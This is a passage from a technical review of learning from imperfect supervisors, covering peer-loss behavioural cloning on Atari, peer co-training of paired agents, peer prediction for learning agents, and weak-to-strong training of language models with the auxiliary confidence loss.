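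For a finite class of M policies, the standard fix replaces log(2/δ) with log(2M/δ). If 1,000 yes-or-no settings define the policy, M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound in the example rises from 6.8% to 93%. If the class contains every possible policy and states never repeat, no bound of this kind can hold, because one policy in the class gets the best possible training score by copying all the recordings but chooses the wrong action everywhere else.

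A second problem is that the theorem places no condition on ξ. At ξ = 0 the objective is plain cloning, and for the older driving agent's noise rates the formula bounds the error at 9.1% with 10,000 steps. But plain cloning of that agent never brakes, so it is wrong in half of the states however many recordings it has. Liu and Guo state the same bound for peer loss only at the corrected weight ξ*. Their bound for smooth losses also includes a term for the complexity of the class of classifiers.

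Results for ordinary behavioural cloning also include this term. For a finite class of policies Π, tasks of H steps and a sample of size n, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites bounds proportional to H log|Π|/n when the expert is deterministic and H√(log|Π|/n) when it acts partly at random. The paper also reports that a rate of 1/√n is unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal, so the rate in Theorem 1 is reasonable, although its constant is not.

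Independence is another strong assumption. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than 10,000 separate situations. The theorem also measures errors only in states that the demonstrator visits. A low error rate there doesn't guarantee a good game score, because a few mistakes can lead the learner into unfamiliar states.

### Results on Atari games

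Wang and colleagues tested PeerBC on four Atari games. The demonstrators were agents trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Training stopped after 1.4 million steps for Pong and 2 million for the others, when the agents were supposed to be 70–90% as good as fully trained ones. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories, and the learners trained only on these. The table gives average game scores over three random seeds.

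| Game | Demonstrator | Plain cloning | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1.0 | Fully trained PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.1 ± 6.6 | 14.7 ± 3.2 | 18.8 ± 0.6 | 16.6 ± 4.0 | 16.7 ± 4.3 | 20.9 ± 0.3 |
| Boxing | 67.5 ± 8.5 | 56.2 ± 7.7 | 67.2 ± 8.4 | 75.6 ± 5.4 | 69.7 ± 4.7 | 89.3 ± 5.4 |
| Enduro | 150.1 ± 23.0 | 138.9 ± 14.1 | 177.9 ± 29.3 | 230.9 ± 73.0 | 230.4 ± 61.6 | 389.6 ± 216.9 |
| Freeway | 21.9 ± 1.7 | 22.0 ± 1.3 | 22.5 ± 0.6 | 22.4 ± 1.3 | 8.9 ± 4.9 | 33.3 ± 0.8 |

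With ξ = 0.5, PeerBC beat the demonstrator in all four games. The improvement averaged 19.5%, but it was 54% on Enduro and averaged only 8% on the other three. The Enduro scores also varied widely between seeds. According to the table, the Enduro demonstrator scored 39% of what the fully trained agent did, far below the stated range, so it left the most room for improvement.

The best weight differed between games, and choosing it required game scores, which a learner with only recordings doesn't have. In a separate Pong test of twelve weights from 0.1 to 1.2, PeerBC beat both plain cloning and SQIL, another imitation method, for weights between 0.1 and 0.7. This range excludes the theoretical weight of 1.

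The largest failure was on Freeway, where raising ξ from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the score from 22.4 to 8.9. In this game the player guides a chicken across a busy road, so moving up is usually the right action. If the demonstrator moves up 95% of the time overall and 94% of the time in some state, the best policy with ξ = 0.5 still moves up 93% of the time in that state. With ξ = 1, moving up has a negative weight because it is slightly less common there than overall, and the policy stops choosing it. Unequal action rates could explain both the size and suddenness of the drop.

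Wang and colleagues also compared imitation methods on CartPole, using a partly trained PPO demonstrator. PeerBC scored 18% higher than plain cloning but lower than DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the states the learner reaches. DAgger with a peer term did much better than DAgger alone. The peer term doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar states, so it makes sense to combine it with a method that does, such as DAgger.

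### Noise removal or a more decisive policy

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. One is that a partly trained agent acts like a noisy version of a fully trained one, and the peer term removes the noise. The other is that the peer term favours policies with low *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the choice of action is. Entropy is zero for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

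They attribute the noise to states that the demonstrator has seen too rarely to learn. That is plausible, but it conflicts with Theorem 1, which requires the same noise rates in every state. If errors concentrate in unfamiliar states, PeerBC has the same weakness that peer loss had with the driving agent in fog.

The entropies they report allow a rough comparison. The last column is calculated from the best PeerBC score for each game.

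| Game | Entropy, demonstrator | Entropy, fully trained PPO | Best gain over demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.201 | 1.250 | 25% |
| Boxing | 1.949 | 1.168 | 12% |
| Enduro | 1.637 | 1.126 | 54% |
| Freeway | 0.318 | 0.171 | 3% |

The gain was smallest on Freeway, where the demonstrator already acted almost deterministically, leaving little to sharpen. On Pong, the demonstrator had slightly lower entropy than the fully trained agent, so extra randomness from incomplete training can't explain the gain there. Four games are too few to show which explanation is right, but this pattern fits sharpening at least as well as noise removal.

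Even the fully trained agents weren't deterministic. On Pong, their most likely action had an average probability of only 49%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that PeerBC can handle experts that act partly at random. It doesn't show that the randomness is useful, and a less random copy might play better than the original agent.

Other work has found that sharpening alone can be enough. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert that acts correctly except for a fixed share of uniformly random choices. An imitator can beat this expert by sampling at a low enough *temperature*, which makes likely choices more likely. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it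 always gave its most likely answer. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Neither study used a peer term, but both results depend on errors that don't repeat. If the demonstrator usually makes the same mistake in the same state, a lower temperature makes the imitator repeat that mistake more often.

Running plain cloning at a range of temperatures and comparing its best scores with PeerBC's would separate the two explanations. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into about 69/31, which is almost what a peer term with ξ = 0.5 produces when actions are equally common. If plain cloning matched PeerBC, decisiveness would be enough to explain the gains. If the agents in the original tests already played their most likely actions, a lower temperature would change nothing, and the gains must have come from a changed ranking of actions or from the way the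 networks trained.

A further test could add errors to a deterministic expert's actions at the driving agent's error rates, so that the most common recorded action is sometimes wrong. Lowering the temperature can't recover the correct action in those states, but the peer term can, provided the errors depend on the state only through the correct action. If the peer term improved on low-temperature cloning in this test, that would be direct evidence that it removes noise.

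Some evidence suggests that the term does more than sharpen the final probabilities. In Wei and colleagues' smoothing experiments, accuracy on Splice with 40% of labels flipped rose from 80.6% at r = 0 to 84.5% at r = −8. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, which uniform sharpening doesn't change, so the gain probably came from less memorising during training. On clean labels, the same setting lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 94.3%.

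### Other ways to learn from imperfect demonstrators

Newer methods often seek more information instead of changing the penalty on one set of demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes one that cleans demonstrations with a diffusion model before cloning them. Another, MEGA-DAgger, filters out unsafe demonstrations and judges several imperfect experts by criteria specific to each scenario. Most of this work comes from robotics, and optimisation researchers often still treat approximate solutions as perfect demonstrations.

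*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for having a noisy expert label the learner's own trajectories. Its algorithm starts with equal weights on a set of candidate policies. In each round, the learner plays an episode by taking the action with the most weighted support in every state, and the expert labels the states it reaches. The algorithm then updates each policy's weight according to how many of those labels it matches. Taking the most supported action makes the learner decisive without a peer term, and the expert keeps providing new labels for the states the learner actually visits. However, the expert must be available throughout training.

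Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use differences between several demonstrators of unknown skill. They model each demonstrator as a mixture of the same good and bad policies, in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded state and action. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, one following the good policy 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the classifier attributes an action to the skilled demonstrator with 90% probability, the action almost certainly came from the good policy. At 50%, it is equally likely to have come from either policy.

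The skill levels are unknown, so training alternates between estimating them and scoring the actions. The scores serve as rewards while the learner practises in the environment, and its attempts help refine the scores. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on optimal demonstrations, even when every demonstrator followed the good policy just 5–15% of the time. As with peer prediction, though, the recordings look the same if "good" and "bad" are swapped. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert about a few recorded actions, and say that one query can be enough.

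## Peer co-training: two agents that imitate each other

In policy co-training, two agents imitate each other while both are still learning, whereas behavioural cloning uses fixed recordings of a demonstrator. *Co-training for Policy Learning* (Song, Lanka and colleagues, 2019) extended co-training from classifiers to agents of this kind.

The CoPiEr framework gives two agents different views of the same task. In one example, the agents look for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. One agent picks points from the network. The other works on the same problem written as equations, and chooses which branch of a search tree to explore next. In simpler cases, both agents have the same actions but see different parts of the state. Both kinds of case require a translation that turns a complete run in one view into a run with the same total reward in the other.

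If the agents have different actions available, both attempt a problem, and the one with the higher reward gives the other its whole run as a demonstration. If they have the same actions available, they use DAgger, with each agent acting as the expert for the other. Each agent then trains to raise its own reward and reduce the difference between its policy and its partner's choices.

For shared actions, Song and colleagues adapt the bound that Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved for classifiers, with the best action in place of the true class. If the two views are conditionally independent given the best action, the rate of disagreement limits the rate of wrong actions, ε. The agent's total reward then falls short of the best possible by at most u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. Leaving sampling error aside, 2% disagreement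 on every action again limits ε to about 2.1%, so over 200 steps the shortfall is at most about 4.2u. That may still be a large loss, because one wrong action can end an episode. Song and colleagues also say that real views typically violate the independence assumption.

On three simulated control tasks, CoPiEr did as well as or better than training on one view in every case except one view of Hopper, a one-legged robot. At the end of training, the average divergence between the two policies was about 2 on Hopper, compared with 0.23 on Swimmer and 0.008 on Acrobot. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents never agreed closely enough for the bound to be informative, perhaps because one view of Hopper was much harder to learn from.

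### Adding the peer term

Wang and colleagues add a peer term to the version with shared actions and call the result PeerCT. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Agent A plays using its own view and records its states, actions and rewards. Agent B does the same.
2. The method translates A's states into B's view, and B chooses an action for each one. A labels B's states in the same way.
3. Each agent updates its policy to raise its reward term plus the PeerBC objective (imitation minus the peer term), with its partner's choices as the demonstrations.

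The next round starts with the updated agents. With ξ = 0, the objective is reward plus plain imitation, as in CoPiEr.

The reward term comes from PPO, and each round uses 128 steps from each of eight parallel copies of the game. In CartPole and Acrobot, one agent doesn't see the first number in the state and the other doesn't see the second. On the Atari games Pong and Breakout, one agent sees the odd columns of pixels and the other sees the even ones. The weight ξ is 0.5 on the first two tasks and 0.2 on Atari.

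These views are far from conditionally independent. In CartPole the two hidden numbers are the cart's position and speed, so both agents see the pole's angle and how fast it is falling. Neighbouring columns of an Atari screen are nearly identical, so an image that misleads one agent will probably mislead the other.

### Results on four games

The table gives the average scores that Wang and colleagues report. In Acrobot, the agent must swing the tip of a two-part pendulum up to a given height. It loses one point per step, so scores closer to zero are better.

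| Game | Agent | Trained alone | CoPiEr | PeerCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A | 148.0 ± 16.5 | 107.5 ± 5.8 | 263.6 ± 36.0 |
| Breakout | B | 137.8 ± 12.5 | 82.7 ± 6.9 | 268.6 ± 33.6 |
| Pong | A | 17.8 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.4 |
| Pong | B | 17.7 ± 0.5 | 16.5 ± 0.2 | 20.4 ± 0.5 |
| Acrobot | A | −136.6 ± 15.6 | −136.2 ± 5.2 | −87.0 ± 3.9 |
| Acrobot | B | −126.4 ± 8.0 | −131.5 ± 4.5 | −87.1 ± 6.3 |
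| CartPole | A | 172.8 ± 5.5 | 174.1 ± 5.1 | 188.8 ± 2.7 |
| CartPole | B | 186.7 ± 8.1 | 174.3 ± 5.4 | 184.7 ± 3.9 |

Plain co-training (CoPiEr) did worse than no co-training on both Atari games. On Breakout it lowered the two agents' scores by 27% and 40%. On CartPole it brought the agents within 0.2 points of each other, but mostly by lowering the better one's score. CoPiEr is therefore a weak baseline, and PeerCT is better compared with agents trained alone. It beat them by 78% and 95% on Breakout and by a wide margin on Acrobot. On Pong, PeerCT came close to the maximum score of 21. On CartPole it helped only agent A.

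On Atari, Wang and colleagues turned on the imitation and peer terms only after 1,000 episodes. The Pong curves run to about 2,500 episodes, so each agent learned from reward alone for a large part of its training. The delay makes sense because an agent gains nothing by imitating an untrained partner. But Wang and colleagues don't mention a similar delay for CoPiEr. If CoPiEr's agents copied each other from the first episode, the delay could account for some of PeerCT's advantage.

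Running PeerCT with ξ = 0 and everything else unchanged, including the delay, would isolate the effect of the peer term. The published comparison doesn't include that run. It also doesn't vary the delay, and the tests of different weights cover only noisy rewards and behavioural cloning. Song and colleagues trained one agent on the complete state as an upper limit. The PeerCT results have no such reference, so it is hard to tell how much either agent lost by seeing only half the columns, or how much a partner could have restored.

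### Two supervisors that keep changing

Wang and colleagues omit a detailed discussion of convergence and describe PeerCT as a straightforward extension of their theorem on behavioural cloning. That theorem, whose proof has gaps, assumes a demonstrator with fixed noise rates that add up to less than 1. Two untrained agents that choose between two actions at random don't meet this condition, because their rates add up to exactly 1. The rates and the states that the agents visit then change with every update. The more A trains on B's choices, the more A's errors resemble B's, so any initial independence between their errors decreases.

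Once the two agents' policies match, plain imitation no longer changes them on average, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. The agents can therefore settle on any shared policy, good or bad, unless the reward changes it.

The peer term keeps changing the policies after they match. Suppose both agents start from the earlier 60/40 split between left and right. With a fixed demonstrator and ξ = 0.2, training would stop at 62.5/37.5. But if the partner then learns from that policy, its best policy is 65.6/34.4, and the first agent sharpens its policy further in response. Each exchange multiplies the distance from 50/50 by 1/(1 − ξ) = 1.25, so both agents always move left by the eighth exchange. Starting from 51/49, this takes eighteen exchanges. The calculation ignores the reward and lets each agent train fully before the next exchange, whereas PeerCT mixes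 small updates, so it shows only the direction of the effect, not its speed.

A small weight can thus make two co-trained agents deterministic, though it would barely change a policy cloned from fixed recordings. This may explain part of the gain on Atari, where agents trained with PPO often still choose actions quite randomly. If the wrong action becomes slightly more likely by chance, the same effect can increase its lead unless the reward counteracts it.

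### Which learning rules reach honest reports

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) solve a simpler version of this problem in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. Two agents work through a sequence of tasks, and on each task both make an observation and then report "yes" or "no". An agent gains a point if its report matches its partner's report on the same task, and loses a point if it matches the partner's report on the previous task. This is correlated agreement, with the previous task as the mismatched one. Each agent can report what it observed, report the opposite, always say "yes" or always say "no".

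Learning rules are commonly required to have *no regret*, which means that in the long run, the agent's average score is no worse than it would have been with the best single strategy against the same reports from its partner. This requirement doesn't rule out constant collapse. Every strategy scores zero against a partner that always says "yes", so two agents in constant collapse have no regret.

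Feng and colleagues prove that changing the score can't fix this. For any scheme that rewards agents based on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret learning rules lead both agents to ignore their observations forever. Under correlated agreement, though, converging to honest reports does guarantee no regret.

Their positive result applies to agents that keep a running total of what each of the four strategies would have earned and use a fixed formula to turn the totals into probabilities of choosing each strategy. The formula must treat all strategies alike, never give a strategy with a lower total a higher probability, and put almost all the probability on a strategy that is far enough ahead. The chance of choosing any other strategy must also shrink fast enough as the lead grows. One such rule, multiplicative weights, makes each strategy's probability proportional to exp(βR),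 where R is its total and β is a positive constant.

Under such rules, the two agents almost surely end up both reporting honestly or both reporting the opposite. The proof requires that the pairs of observations be independent across tasks, that all four combinations can occur, and that each matching combination is more likely than either mixed one. After a reader found a problem in the original theorem, Feng and colleagues added the condition on how fast other choices become rare. Without it, the probability of the shared strategy still tends to 1, but the agents may never stop trying other strategies.

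An agent that always says "yes" scores 1 on a task if its partner has just switched to "yes", −1 if the partner has just switched to "no", and 0 otherwise. These scores cancel over time, so the agent's total stays between −1 and 1. Honest and reversed reports always have opposite scores, so their totals add up to zero, and at any time at least one of them is zero or higher. The constant strategies therefore can't take over.

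Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each agent's observations are right 80% of the time. If one agent is honest and the other reverses its reports, each loses 0.18 per task on average, which eventually leads one of them to change. If both are honest, each gains 0.18 per task on average. After 100 tasks, honesty has earned about 18 points more than always saying "yes" would have, which makes both agents even more likely to stay honest. The same process can also make both agents keep reversing their reports.

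The paper's simulations don't test the theorem. The code drew observations from a distribution that violates one of the theorem's assumptions, and the convergence measure also counted pairs that had settled on a constant answer.

PeerCT is very different from this setting. Its agents adjust the parameters of neural networks instead of choosing among four strategies, and their actions affect which states come next. They also have to learn what their observations mean, whereas the agents in the theorem receive observations of fixed quality. Reward should at least prevent PeerCT's agents from settling on reversed actions, since these would score badly in the game. But even an exact counterpart of the theorem would only guarantee that agents report what they observe, so two agents that made the same wrong observation would both report it.

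### An obstacle that both agents miss

Suppose two driving agents fail to recognise an obstacle in 10% of states and always turn left there, although turning right is correct. In the other 90% of states they turn left 40% of the time, so overall they turn left in 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of states.

In a state with the obstacle, agent A's partner always chooses left. If we score matches, turning left earns A 1 − 0.46ξ, and turning right earns −0.54ξ. Left is ahead by 1 with plain imitation and by 0.77 − (−0.27) = 1.04 with ξ = 0.5, and no positive weight ξ puts right ahead. The peer term slightly strengthens the mistake because left is more common in these states than elsewhere, so it looks like a response to something real.

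Only the reward from the environment can correct the mistake, and the peer term can make that harder. Suppose turning right is worth 10 points more than turning left in these states. Let q be the probability that A turns right there, while its partner still always turns left. With plain imitation, A maximises

10q + log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 90%. From any starting probability above zero, the reward pulls A towards that value. With ξ = 0.5, the objective becomes

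10q + 0.77 log(1 − q) − 0.27 log q.

The last term grows without limit as q approaches zero. If A starts by turning right more than about 2.9% of the time, it moves towards 92%. Below that, it moves towards always turning left, even though the reward favours turning right. A would no longer get stuck there if its partner started turning right in more than about 28% of these states, but the partner is stuck in the same way.

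Starting imitation late, as PeerCT does on Atari, can let the agents correct such errors through reward before they reinforce them in each other. The agents must still try turning right often enough to learn that it earns more reward, and at least one agent's view must distinguish these states from others. If neither agent can see the obstacle, reward can't change what they do in these states without also changing what they do in every state that looks the same.

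### Recent pairs of models

Shared error is also a concern in medical imaging. In *Endo-SemiS* (2025), two networks learn from each other to mark regions in endoscopic video. The paper warns that a consistently wrong network can bias its partner. To counter this, the method brings the networks' internal features and outputs closer together on labelled images, which makes training steadier but doesn't guarantee correct answers on unlabelled ones.

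In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026), a language model and a graph neural network label examples for each other. To limit what a weak partner can teach, each passes on only its most confident labels, starting with a small fraction and increasing it as training proceeds. This serves the same purpose as PeerCT's delay on Atari, but it depends on confident labels being more accurate. This is not true of the driving agents, which always turn left at the obstacle and so are most confident where they are wrong.

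A slowly changing supervisor can make training more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains a language model without correct answers, and one version takes its labels from a lagging copy of the model. The labels became steadily more accurate as the copy improved. When the copy was frozen throughout training, label accuracy hardly changed. The supervisor therefore has to keep learning, but more slowly than the model it supervises.

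*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that several language models judging the same answers converge to honest judgements, assuming that they start and stay close to honesty and that their errors are conditionally independent. Each model earns a score based on the determinant measure behind the DMI loss, and the method adjusts the model's probabilities of judging an answer correct without retraining it. There are other equilibria further from honesty. For example, if every model always says "correct", all the determinants are zero and no model can raise its score by changing alone.

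In tests by Chen and colleagues, three models with about 7 billion parameters each judged answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their accuracies were 42.4%, 46.2% and 62.7% before the exchange, and between 68% and 69.1% afterwards. Even the strongest model improved, so the weaker ones didn't simply copy it. Chen and colleagues argue that the errors are independent because the models run separately, but separate models can learn the same misconceptions, and two of these three are built on Qwen models.

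*Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has two language models take turns training, so that the supervisor doesn't change while the learner trains. One model stays frozen and comments on the other's answers to science questions while the other trains, and then they swap. The learner trains to answer as it would if it had seen the comments and one of its own correct answers.

A model may tutor only if it scores well enough on held-out questions with known answers. For each of two subjects, the method measures how far the model falls below the better of the two scores, as a percentage of that score. If the two shortfalls add up to more than 20%, the model gives no comments in that round. Comments from models that failed this test turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as comments from models that passed. On the easiest questions, the rates were 4.75% for models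 that failed and 1.13% for models that passed. On the hardest, they were 21.88% and 13.79%.

Both models improved in both subjects in all three pairs tested. They scored 0.3 to 8.3 points higher than models trained in the same way without a partner's comments. However, the method uses known answers both to choose the tutors and to identify the learner's correct attempts. Like the reward for the driving agents, these answers can expose a mistake that both models make.

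## A strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels

*Be My Tutor* let a model comment on its partner's answers only if its own score was high enough. In *weak-to-strong training*, the supervisor is deliberately the less capable model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem they expect in future, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

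They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Most of the labels were *soft*, meaning that they gave a probability for each answer. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, served as the ceiling. When the student scores higher than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*, and they measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

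PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3 = 0.42. A less capable student reached only 60.7% but had a higher PGR of 0.58, because its ceiling was 63.7% and PGR measures how much of the gap between the supervisor and the student's own ceiling the student closes.

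A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, although it fits its training labels as well as possible. With plain training, the student can do better than its supervisor only if it fails to copy some of the supervisor's errors.

### A loss that lets the student overrule its supervisor

Burns and colleagues added an *auxiliary confidence loss* to make such copying less likely. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the supervisor's. Let f̂ be the student's own answer after rounding, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The student minimises

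(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂),

where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probability and a target, and α is the weight of the confidence term. This is the same as training on one mixed target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, but the student leans towards "no", so f̂ = 0. The target is then 52.5% at α = 0.25, 35% at α = 0.5 and 17.5% at α = 0.75. At the lowest weight, the label still moves the student to "yes", while at the other two the student keeps its answer and becomes more confident in it. If the threshold is 50% and α is above one half, the target always falls on the same side of the threshold as the student's answer, however certain the supervisor is. The student's answer to an example can then change only because of what it learns from other examples, not because of that example's label.

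The weight has to start low because the student doesn't know the task before training, and a large weight would reinforce its guesses. Burns and colleagues raised the weight, α, steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a maximum of 0.75, the weight passes one half after about 13% of training, so the student has to do most of its learning from the labels before then.

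A fixed threshold of 50% could also cause constant collapse, because a student that leaned towards "yes" on every example would train itself to lean further. Burns and colleagues instead set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits their tasks, which have balanced classes. If only 10% of examples were truly positive, this threshold would wrongly round at least 40% of each batch to "yes", so they advise estimating the share of positives from the supervisor's predictions when classes are unbalanced. Adjusting the threshold made little difference for most models and datasets but a large difference for a few.

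### Results in 2023

These experiments used models up to GPT-4, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
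| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Passing labels through models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the replies first |

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The half-and-half threshold is practical only for tasks with few possible answers, so it isn't practical for choosing chess moves. Passing labels through intermediate models gave only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

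### Which errors the student copies

With plain training, students' agreement with their supervisors often exceeded the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, the student's accuracy exceeded its agreement with the supervisor, which on a task with two answers means that the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

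Students also copied their supervisors more as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce every error, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced these errors with random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the supervisor's original labels, the student recovered roughly the accuracy of those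 original labels. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as networks trained on human labels keep the annotators' habitual mistakes.

In the most extreme test, each question included the supervisor's answer, which made copying trivial. The average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. This matters for the paper's larger aim because future models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

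### The confidence loss and the peer term

Like the confidence regulariser derived from peer loss, the peer term also makes a learner more confident, but it uses different information. The table shows the output each objective favours when the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40% on an example. The confidence loss uses α = 0.5 and a fixed threshold of 50%, and the peer term uses ξ = 0.5.

| Student's current answer | Supervisor's overall rate of "yes" | Plain training | Confidence loss | Peer term |
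|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| No | 25% | 40% | 20% | 55% |
| Yes | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| No | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The confidence loss moves the output towards the student's current answer regardless of the supervisor's overall rate, while the peer term's effect depends only on that rate.

Now suppose the question concerns a popular myth. The supervisor assigns 70% probability to the false answer "yes", compared with an average of 50% for "yes" across all questions. The peer term raises the 70% to 90%, whatever the student knows. With the confidence loss, the probability falls to 35% if the student knows the myth is false, so the student overrules its supervisor, but rises to 85% if the student believes the myth.

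If "yes" is the correct answer and the supervisor again gives it 70%, the peer term's 90% is an improvement. The confidence loss would move a student that wrongly answers "no" to only 35% on "yes", so the student would keep its mistake. The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing errors, while the peer term reinforces errors that the supervisor makes on particular kinds of question. Neither term helps when both models give the myth as their answer.

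The half-and-half threshold lets the confidence loss correct a general bias too. A student that has learned the older driving agent's rates gives braking a probability of 40% where braking is right and 10% where it is wrong. If both situations are equally common, the threshold falls between the two rates. With α = 0.5, the targets become 70% and 5%, so the student learns to brake where braking is right. This works because the method assumes that half the correct answers are "yes", which is true in this example. The peer term doesn't require knowing that share.

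### Newer models

Later tests give only weak evidence for the confidence loss. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the 2023 results, in which the loss also had little effect at this scale.

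*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used the confidence loss with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 0.46. Goel and colleagues didn't train the same students without the loss, so the result doesn't show whether it helped.

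Other recent methods choose which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct, and keeps only the labels with the highest scores. In tests on general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one. The student scored 80.9% with this filter, 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% with correct labels. The filter needs some correct labels, though they can come from a different dataset with the same question format. It worked less well when the format changed.

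PGR also has the weakness that it can be high before the student is trained. The large model scored 73.8% before training and its supervisor only 43.1%, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score. By that measure, the filter recovered 96% of the possible gain, and random weak labels recovered 12%.

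*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to search for better methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a 4-billion-parameter one in judging chatbot replies. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could check the PGR of each attempt as often as they liked, so the labels still guided their search.

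One of the agents' methods relied heavily on the predictions the student made before training. It also worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. Another method estimated how the supervisor's noise rates varied between examples, then used Bayes' rule to combine each label with the student's initial prediction. This second method reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original test, but on Anthropic's production data with Claude Sonnet 4 it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the student's initial preferences, which, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. The confidence loss has the same limitation, since it can only strengthen predictions the student already makes.

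### When a student can exceed its supervisor

Given unlimited data, a student that can represent its supervisor's answers will eventually copy them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that larger student language models beat their supervisors only when training data was limited, and matched them when there was enough data. In a simplified model, however, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) identifies one regime where the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, and another where a large enough student benefits from more labels.

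Several theories link the student's gain to its *misfit*, which is how far its predictions remain from the supervisor's labels after training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that, on average,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε.

Disagreement therefore guarantees a gain only when it exceeds ε. The remainder ε is zero if the student predicts the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced the same student. Averaging removes errors specific to one supervisor but keeps any that they all share. The theory also suggests that a student benefits from predicting more confidently, which supports the idea behind the confidence loss.

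*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) examines which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits. For linear learners and squared error, the student inherits only the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher if the student can't represent most of that supervisor's error.

Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell whether training will help. In their example, two situations have the same inputs, supervisors' answers and students' predictions, but different correct answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels raises the student's squared error by 1 in one situation and lowers it by 3 in the other. They therefore use some correct labels to decide which supervisors to trust.

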